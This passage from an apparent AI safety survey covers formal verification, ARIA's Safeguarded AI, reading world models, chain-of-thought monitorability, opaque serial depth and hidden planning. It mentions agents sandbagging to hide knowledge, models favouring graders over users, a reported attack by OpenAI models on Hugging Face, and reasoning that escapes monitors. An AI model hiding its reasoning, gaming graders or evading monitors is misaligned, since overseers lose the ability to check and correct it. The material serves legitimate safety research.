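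Davidad's architecture partly addresses the risk of a badly written objective or a learned optimiser hidden in the planner, because the verifier should reject any plan that breaks the specification, whichever of these produced it. This protection depends on whether the specification forbids enough. Davidad hopes to find a limited set of conditions that would rule out the worst outcomes, rather than write down everything people value. He compares these conditions to laws, which have reduced harm without defining a good life.

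One more rule, such as a requirement to switch off the red light after every trip, would solve this problem, but somebody has to foresee the problem or find it in a test. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept, such as harm, must be incomplete. An incomplete specification can still be useful, as incomplete laws are, but a very capable planner would search for gaps much more thoroughly than most people do.

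Byrnes's objection is stronger against LeCun's design, which adds safety terms to the cost function but does not require a proof about the chosen plan. It is weakest against a narrow belief-desire-intention agent, whose rules allow only a few actions, but such an agent also couldn't do most of what people want from advanced AI.

### How much of the world a proof can cover

Even a perfect specification would need an accurate world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved properties of the program and did not try to prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson notes that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software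 accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

The dangers people most fear from AI are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict from physics whether a new virus would harm people, a computer would have to simulate a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell. Simulating a body would also require knowing its starting state, and Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain.

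One commenter answered that Dickson had replaced a modest proposal with an impossible one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Its designers would have to compare sequences with a list, but they would not have to model the human body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but not for a virus that an AI has just invented.

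Dickson also wrote that most advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach only requires a limit on the probability of harm, which the specification can state. In the red-light example, that limit depended almost entirely on ε. Dickson would presumably object that ε is an estimate, not a guarantee. He would be right, but a design that shows which estimate matters is still better than one that hides it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

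They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can make complicated plans that work. If the world is predictable enough for such plans, they say, it should be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose a part of the world that is easy to predict. The verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong with a plan, including in the parts that are hard to predict.

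People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, proposes the approach for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could model everything a person might do in response to such a system. If the model allowed for every possible reaction to a message, some would be harmful, so the verifier would block nearly every message. If it allowed for fewer, a manipulative system might find a reaction that the model left out.

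Supporters can avoid part of this problem by designing systems to be verifiable. One of them pointed out in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this removes the need to verify arbitrary software. But it limits the approach to tasks for which people can write both a good specification and a good world model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and objects mainly to papers that claim too much for it.

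### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Davidad led at first. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits while they balanced electricity grids or improved clinical trials. This would have tested the whole approach, including world models of complicated physical systems.

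The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled a strand of machine-learning research, for which it had set aside £18 million. Davidad explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA (2026) reported in April that he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 position paper.

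In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, although Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices.

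Neither reason shows that the original design was unworkable. The first even suggests that proofs may become easy to produce sooner than the design's supporters expected. But easier proofs do little to solve the problems that Dickson and Byrnes describe. Those problems are comparatively mild in cybersecurity, because a program is already a formal object and engineers can often state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter built to carry people.

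Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to understand those especially well. She also leaves open how much the work can rely on AI agents, which depends on how well their developers have aligned them. A proof checker can catch an agent's invalid proof but not a misleading specification that the agent helped write.

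ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team will then attack each verified system, which should help reveal threats that the proofs' assumptions left out. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

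## Can the world model of a trained system be found and read?

The researchers in ARIA's programme can read a world model because somebody wrote it down. A trained network comes with no written description of what it has learned about the world, so an inspector first has to establish whether it has a world model at all, then find it among the weights and activations, and then work out whether its concepts match any that people use. A network could contain an excellent model of the warehouse that nobody can locate, or an inspector could locate the model but fail to recognise its representation of a person.

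### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions. Their proof includes a procedure for extracting this knowledge from its choices, without looking inside the agent.

The procedure makes the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 0.2 chance of meeting a person on each trip down an aisle. An inspector tells it to switch on a red or a green lamp and then make 100 trips. If it chose green, it succeeds by meeting people on at most k trips. If it chose red, it succeeds by meeting people on more than k. Red is the better choice when k is low, and a robot that always makes the better choice will change to green at k = 20 as k increases.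 From this change, the inspector can infer a probability of about 0.2, even if nothing in the robot's network looks like a table of risks.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate, δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If this holds for all goals made of up to n steps, the procedure's estimate of a probability P satisfies

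> |estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate of a true probability of 0.2 is off by at most 0.06. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate, so a robot with δ = 0.9 gives the same precision if n is 901. But the bound is weak for rare events. For a true probability of 0.001, the error for the robot with δ = 0.1 can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned how often a rare accident happens.

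The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that each state can be reached from every other, that the world's rules never change, and that the agent can observe it completely. A real warehouse breaks the last two assumptions, because its workers change their habits and it has blind corners. The proof also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent aims only at the immediate result of its next action, nobody can work out these probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly.

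They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's main condition. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

The main limitation for an inspector is that the theorem covers only agents whose beliefs are accurate enough for them to choose well. The robot that put the risk of a collision at 0.01 would choose the wrong lamp too often to meet the condition. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure can also recover mistaken beliefs, if one assumes that the agent has a world model and acts almost optimally according to it. The procedure also requires the agent to pursue the goals people give it, so an agent that wanted to hide what it knew could choose the wrong lamp on purpose.

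*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe. The result covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the actual states, whether or not the agent can see them. The agent can move at random until it has visited the right places, and only its first choice, between the two lamps, requires any knowledge. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

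### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses,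 positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in every sample.

This is consistent with the theorem because the two groups define "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate estimate of what happens next, and the orbit network has something close to that. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to use the quantities that determine the motion when it learns a related task. To predict how a robot will behave in a new job, an inspector needs the stricter kind of world model.

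*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it never did well. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, added noise to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

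A linear probe of the activity of a network that used only two positions explained 99.9% of the variation in the force, but only about 90% of the variation in the shape of the orbit. A network that used 100 positions represented the ellipse, which Johannes Kepler had described before Newton, almost perfectly and the force only roughly. It also made better long-range predictions than the two-position network.

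So the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of transformers. But an inspector could not have guessed from prediction accuracy which concepts a network had learned, and the more accurate network was the one without a precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues also knew what to look for, and they point out that probes can only find a quantity somebody has already thought of.

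### Reading an Othello board

The best-known attempt to locate a world model used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, probes could recover the whole board from the network's activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

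The original probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes could read the board if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network represented the pieces relative to the player whose turn it was, so researchers who looked only for colours would have had a harder time reading it.

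A probe's score alone can also mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing the score with a floor, which is how well simple facts about the input predict the same quantity, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. In one experiment, a change in the data cut a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% afterwards, so the lower score was not evidence that the network represented the quantity less well.

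Garg also revisited four influential claims about what language models represent: geography, Othello boards, truth and user characteristics. Some held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others. For Othello-GPT, the editing experiments are better evidence than any probe score because they show that the network uses what the probe found.

But a network trained on Othello may use its representation of the board only for choosing moves. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that used its board representation for these tasks should give the same answer for each sequence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and a transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71.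 The pretrained transformer scored 0.62 at giving different answers for different boards, and the other scored 0.84.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Some networks trained to draw the board often drew an incorrect one with the same legal moves as the correct board. In the warehouse, a probe might recover each worker's position from the robot's network even if the robot, in a new task, used only whether the aisle was blocked.

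Training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a network trained on championship games instead of random legal ones. This network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues looked for the game's rules in the version trained on random games. Probes trained on labelled examples accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished different ways of breaking the rules.

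They then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how much the network's activity changed from one move to the next. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, this method picked out the illegal move about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 75% with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. This gap is discouraging for safety work, because people inspecting an advanced system will often lack labelled examples of what it knows.

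Another successor, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), gives more reason for optimism. The researchers trained each network on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, for example, trapped discs disappeared instead of changing colour. The networks mostly used one representation of the board for both games, and the researchers could edit that representation in one game almost as well with a probe made for the other as with the game's own probe.

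They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions representing the two boards at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Because the network had learned the same structure twice, a tool that could read one part of its world model might also work on other parts, though someone would still have to recognise a board first.

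### Finding diamond in an unfamiliar model

Othello is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a board is. Ontology identification is harder because the system may describe the world in different terms than we do. Soares and Fallenstein, who used diamond as their example, left open which kinds of world model make ontology identification possible.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine that makes as much diamond as it can, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To remove other difficulties, the article assumes the machine has unlimited computing power and no rivals. Even so, it calls writing such a program a very difficult open problem.

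Designers could fix the machine's concepts in advance, but this can make all its theories wrong. Suppose they gave it the physics of 1900, in which atoms are basic objects, and wrote a rule that counts the right atoms. *Ontology identification* points out that our universe is "nuclear and quantum-mechanical", so the machine's theories would all mistakenly treat atoms as basic.

The other option is to let the machine learn whatever physics fits the evidence. Its best model might then contain only quantum fields. A rule that looks for objects labelled "carbon" would find none and give every plan a score of zero. Someone has to specify which patterns in the fields count as carbon atoms. The new physics also includes cases that the old definition didn't cover, such as atoms with two extra neutrons, and someone has to decide whether those count.

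When people build a world model from concepts they chose, they don't have to search for those concepts later, but the choice limits what the model can describe. For a learned model, designers might prefer to train a second system to translate its contents into terms people understand, rather than define the concepts themselves.

### A reporter for the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu examined that idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, but the predicted footage would look fine.

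So the designers add a reporter, a network that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer. The reporter might learn to translate the information in that activity, or it might learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the footage and give that as its answer. The two kinds of reporter differ only when people are wrong, which is when the designers most need accurate answers.

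Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If thieves had fooled people in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the reporter that imitates people would match all 1,000 labels, while the honest one would match 990. Preferring the simpler reporter does not help much either. If the AI's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them may be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a method that would work even in the worst case but did not find one.

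Later researchers have made progress where they already knew what to look for, as with Othello boards or the representation of a grader that Anthropic found in Claude Fable 5. Garg's comparison suggests testing a reporter by comparing its answers with what people believe after watching the footage. If its answers are no more accurate, there is no evidence that it translates anything. Researchers would have to stage thefts so that they knew where the diamond was, and a reporter that passed could still fail on tricks nobody had thought to stage. If neither the footage nor the AI's other inputs contained a sign of a theft, the theft would be missing from the AI's world model too.

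Richens and colleagues suggest using their procedure to learn what a capable agent knows when it knows more than its supervisor. The procedure works from the agent's choices, so it does not need a reporter. But in the vault, the inspector would have to offer the AI goals about the diamond itself. If people can judge success only from the cameras, the AI may learn to treat these as goals about the footage. Cifuentes observes that an agent can perform perfectly on goals about observations without knowing the world behind them. It therefore remains difficult to specify "diamond" in terms the AI shares with us.

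### Whether reading the world model would be enough

Thane Ruthenis is more hopeful. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he supposes that people could read and edit an AI's entire world model, while its plans and goals stayed opaque. He argues that this would be enough for alignment. People could find the concept they cared about and train the AI to pursue it, instead of something easy to measure. They could also discard everything except the world model, including the old goals, whether good or bad, and then train a new planner on it or write one by hand.

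The target could be willingness to accept correction, or doing what a person means by an instruction, rather than human values, which may be too confused to correspond to any one concept. Finding concepts in the world model would also solve the vault problem, because people could look up the diamond there directly.

Ruthenis thinks this is achievable because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the useful ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world and not on who is summarising it. For example, trees of one species differ in many details but share limits on their shape and on where they can grow. Any mind trying to predict a forest without much computation will keep those limits and drop the details, so it should end up with a concept much like our "tree".

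He also argues from engineering that a planner may need any fact about the world, so all the facts have to be available to it in a consistent format. If inspectors worked out that format, they could decode the whole world model at once. He sees less reason to expect a consistent format in an AI's goals and habits.

Ruthenis also cites evidence against his own view. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower accordingly but did not mention it when asked about Rome. A system with one organised store of facts should have done both. Ruthenis expects either that more capable systems will need such a store or that researchers have not yet recognised it in current systems.

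One commenter replied that the same world can be divided in many ways. For instance, people can sort a population by profession or by ethnicity, and each sorting supports different predictions. An AI might contain several concepts that roughly match "what people value", or none, depending on how its developers trained it. Searching a finished AI for good goals would then be unsatisfactory, so developers would have to influence which concepts it learned. Ruthenis agreed that an AI learns only the abstractions it has a use for, and that human values might be muddled in this way. He expected his other targets to be more concrete, and said that if they were not, the hypothesis would have failed.

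Another commenter noted that even if the hypothesis is true, people can read a concept only if the AI has learned it properly and people can understand it. That seems likely for trees and dogs, but much less certain for the concepts that matter most in alignment.

The 2026 experiments partly support both positions. Chawla and colleagues found that a network reused one structure for games with different rules and symbols, as Ruthenis would expect. But this was agreement within one network, which is weaker than agreement between a network and people. Liu and colleagues found that similar networks, trained on the same kind of orbits, learned different concepts because of one design choice. Ruthenis could fairly answer that physicists know both sets of concepts. But someone who needed to read the force from a network would have had to choose the right design before training it.

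I find the commenters' side more convincing on what to do in practice.

### What a task leaves out

Even a complete translation can't recover a fact that the network never kept. In Ruthenis's harmless example, an AI trained to drive a car has no reason to track planes overhead. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that models trained only to support a task, such as MuZero, may omit facts that matter for safety. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the system needs to know to act safely.

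Suppose developers train the warehouse robot's world model only to predict delivery times. A pallet in the aisle delays the robot by five seconds, and so does a person. The network can make perfect predictions with a single concept, "five-second obstacle". If someone later adds a rule against driving close to people, such a world model will have no concept of a person for the rule to refer to.

Other kinds of world model have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that people can watch the output of a model that generates video, but realistic images can hide mistakes about physics. A model that represents objects and the space around them makes it easier to see where a robot could go, but may miss rare or partly hidden objects.

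Developers can reduce the risk of omissions by also training the model to predict harm, or to tell people from pallets, but they have to think of the distinction first. If they didn't, an inspector who searches the finished network for "person" and finds nothing still has to work out whether the concept is missing or the probe is too weak. Garg's ceiling can help the inspector decide. If a separate classifier can tell people from pallets in the robot's camera images, the images contain the information, and repeated failure to find it in the network would suggest that training discarded it.

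## Can plans be kept in readable text, or do networks plan out of sight?

Plans may be easier to read than world models, because some AI systems write their plans in ordinary language before they act, and an inspector can read these without searching the network's weights. But a written plan helps the inspector only if the system follows it and does no important planning elsewhere.

### Plans as text

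Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the case for language agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a language model plus a scaffold that calls it repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as text between calls. In the warehouse, the stored text might include the goal "deliver the crates by noon", the belief "aisle 4 is empty" and the plan "take aisle 4". A supervisor who knows that aisle 4 is full of people can correct the belief by editing the text, and the next call to the model starts from the corrected version.

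Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design eases three problems. People can state a goal in words instead of inventing a reward that captures it. The agent takes its goal from the stored text, so it is less likely to pursue some other goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Anyone can also read what the agent believes and intends. They concluded that language agents significantly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI.

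The argument about goals now looks too optimistic. Stored words affect an agent only through the language model that reads them, and that model's behavior also depends on what its training instilled. The later versions of o3 favored their grader over users, so an agent built on such a model could have "serve the customers" as its written goal and still do what a grader would reward. Similarly, if the scaffold's code told the model to do the opposite of each stored instruction, someone who read only the instructions would be wrong every time about what the agent was meant to do.

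In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, made a related case for preserving the readable reasoning that models write before they answer. They called this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

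Readable chains of thought have already been useful after an accident. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

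### How much a model can do before it writes

Language models write out their reasoning partly because of their architecture. In a standard transformer, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and the model then writes one token, which is a word or part of a word. To continue from that result, the model has to read the token back in at the bottom of the stack. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem. Korbak and colleagues summarise the safety argument as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

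Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument quantitative. They break a computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the points where people can read the result. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two readable points. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Another arrangement of the same computation might have a shorter chain, so in practice researchers calculate upper limits on the depth.

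Their small example is a network that takes one number, passes it through two layers of four neurons and returns one number. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and sets any negative result to zero (one step). Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and sets any negative result to zero (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition.

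> opaque serial depth = 2 + 4 + 3 = 9

If the network wrote down its answer in a form people could read, took that as its next input and repeated this 100 times, the depth would still be 9. If it passed on something unreadable instead, the depth would be 900.

For Google's Gemma 3 language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard transformers:

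> depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length adds only 60. The model can reason for thousands of tokens without exceeding this depth, because each token can be read.

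A depth of 5,160 still allows a lot of planning. A network could value the 1,000 routes that the warehouse planner compared in parallel, then find the highest value in ten more steps by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A long plan in which every move depends on the one before would be harder. Simulating 500 moves in turn, at 50 operations each, would take 25,000 steps, so the network would have to find a shortcut or write something down along the way.

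Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve a standard class of planning problems in general, if widely believed conjectures hold. The result concerns the hardest cases, and many harmful plans could be easier. A network's limited depth is therefore a reason to expect it to write out long, intricate plans as text, but it can still make a short plan internally.

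### Designs that reason in internal states

Engineers can remove the limit by letting a network reuse its internal results without turning them into words. The mildest version is the looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two small examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 blocks of layers twice, for a total of 44, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192. Running the 60-layer network's layers twice would raise its depth from 5,160 to 10,320.

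Other designs allow much more hidden reasoning. Meta's COCONUT feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input, instead of a token. If the 60-layer network took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be about 5.2 million. Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. A model that stored unreadable memories and later built on them would have no fixed limit on its depth, because each session could continue the hidden reasoning of the last.

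Among frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the one most suspected of planning out of sight. Shortly before the model's release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique made it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

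OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, but he notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it and that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

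If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from a design like COCONUT and would still have to write down a long chain of reasoning. Several experts in Kahn's report were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Looping is easy to extend gradually, since a company that has built a model with two passes can try three in the next one.

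Better public evidence exists for DiffusionGemma, a smaller model from Google DeepMind that certainly does some of its computing in internal states. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on a readable draft and a set of vectors that people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a depth of 608,016 if the information passed between revisions counts as unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which Google based DiffusionGemma. If that information counts as readable, the ratio is only 1.1.

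To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers restricted the vectors so that each position carried information about only a few likely tokens. With only the eight most likely, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also worked, and most of those were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. In practice, the model tends to stop after 12 to 16 revisions, which cuts the larger depth figure to about a third.

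Computation that a model doesn't write out can sometimes still be read, but someone has to check whether it can. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how Google designed and trained DiffusionGemma, whose vectors stay close to the ones that stand for words. More training on outcomes could change that. DiffusionGemma can also revise an early word because of a later one, so someone who reads every draft may still not know how the model got from one to the next. Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

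The gap between 28.6 and 1.1 also shows how much the measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to write it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since changed the kind of information it carries. People can apply this rule before training begins, so depth is useful for deciding which designs to build. But text still counts as readable if further training garbles it, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand what the model writes.

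### Doing more within the same depth

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in some tests GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide for monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be because the network is deeper or because it is more capable overall. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that some changes of architecture improve reasoning without written steps, as does lower perplexity (better prediction of text). They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be more able to work without writing.

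This weakens the architectural argument. Capping a network's depth limits its longest chain of hidden steps but not how much it can achieve with them, just as a chess master sees more in ten seconds than a beginner does. A company could keep the same architecture for years while its models came to write down less of the reasoning that mattered.

Raschka's more reassuring explanation for short reasoning is that better models make fewer mistakes and have less to correct. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret because it uses fewer. His point is a fair warning against treating length as a measure of openness. But false starts can show a monitor which options the model considered, and that information is lost when the mistakes disappear.

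### Plans that researchers have found inside networks

The best-known example of unwritten planning in a language model comes from rhyming couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes them, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features in the model, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before writing any of the second line, the model already represented possible rhymes, and it wrote the line to end in "rabbit" (Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*).

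Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features for the planned word and added those for another, and Claude wrote a different ending. The same change had no effect at other positions in the text, so the researchers had found the plan and the place where Claude used it.

Even a model that writes one token at a time can benefit from looking ahead. In the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher gives the example of asking what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin the answer with "An" rather than "A", Claude has to predict that "astronomer" comes next. This is planning on a very small scale, and the rhyme example extends it to a line of verse, but neither involves planning actions in the world.

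Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Using linear probes, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. Activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes, showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. An inspector who used only probes would have reported a plan in many models that were not using it there.

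Researchers have found longer plans in networks that play games. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or planner.

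The researchers trained probes to find concepts useful for planning, and used the probes to watch plans form in the agent's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the plan and the agent's behaviour both changed. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once, exploring many paths in parallel. The agent began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to do better when given more time to compute.

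In 2025 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked out the mechanism in a network of this kind. For each square, certain activations represent the direction of a planned move, and their strength helps determine which of several possible paths the network keeps. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the chess network Leela. In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

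The Sokoban agent fits the argument about depth. Its network is recurrent (it carries an internal state from one step to the next), so it can work on a plan for a long time without producing readable text. The results are also encouraging for inspection, because the researchers could find such a plan, read it and change it. But they knew what to look for, since a Sokoban plan is a path across a grid, and nobody knows nearly as well how a network would represent a plan to reorganise a company.

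### How a search can produce another search

The Sokoban agent is also a small example of a learned optimiser, a search process that arises inside a trained system and has its own standard for a good result. Training searches over possible settings of a network's weights, and the network it produces can itself carry out a search.

This happens because a search can replace a very long list of answers. Suppose the warehouse has 20 aisles, each either clear or blocked on a given day, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. A network could memorise the best route for each, but a general method for finding routes would take much less space and would also work for combinations that were not in the training data. If training favours networks that do well without memorising everything, it will often favour ones that search.

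The training score does not determine the goal of a network's inner search. If a network is trained to deliver crates to loading bays, and every loading bay in the training warehouses has a blue door, a network that searches for the quickest way to a blue door gets a perfect score. In a new warehouse where the blue doors lead to the staff canteen, it will plan just as skilfully but deliver the crates to the canteen. Demski and Garrabrant's problem of subsystem alignment includes cases like this.

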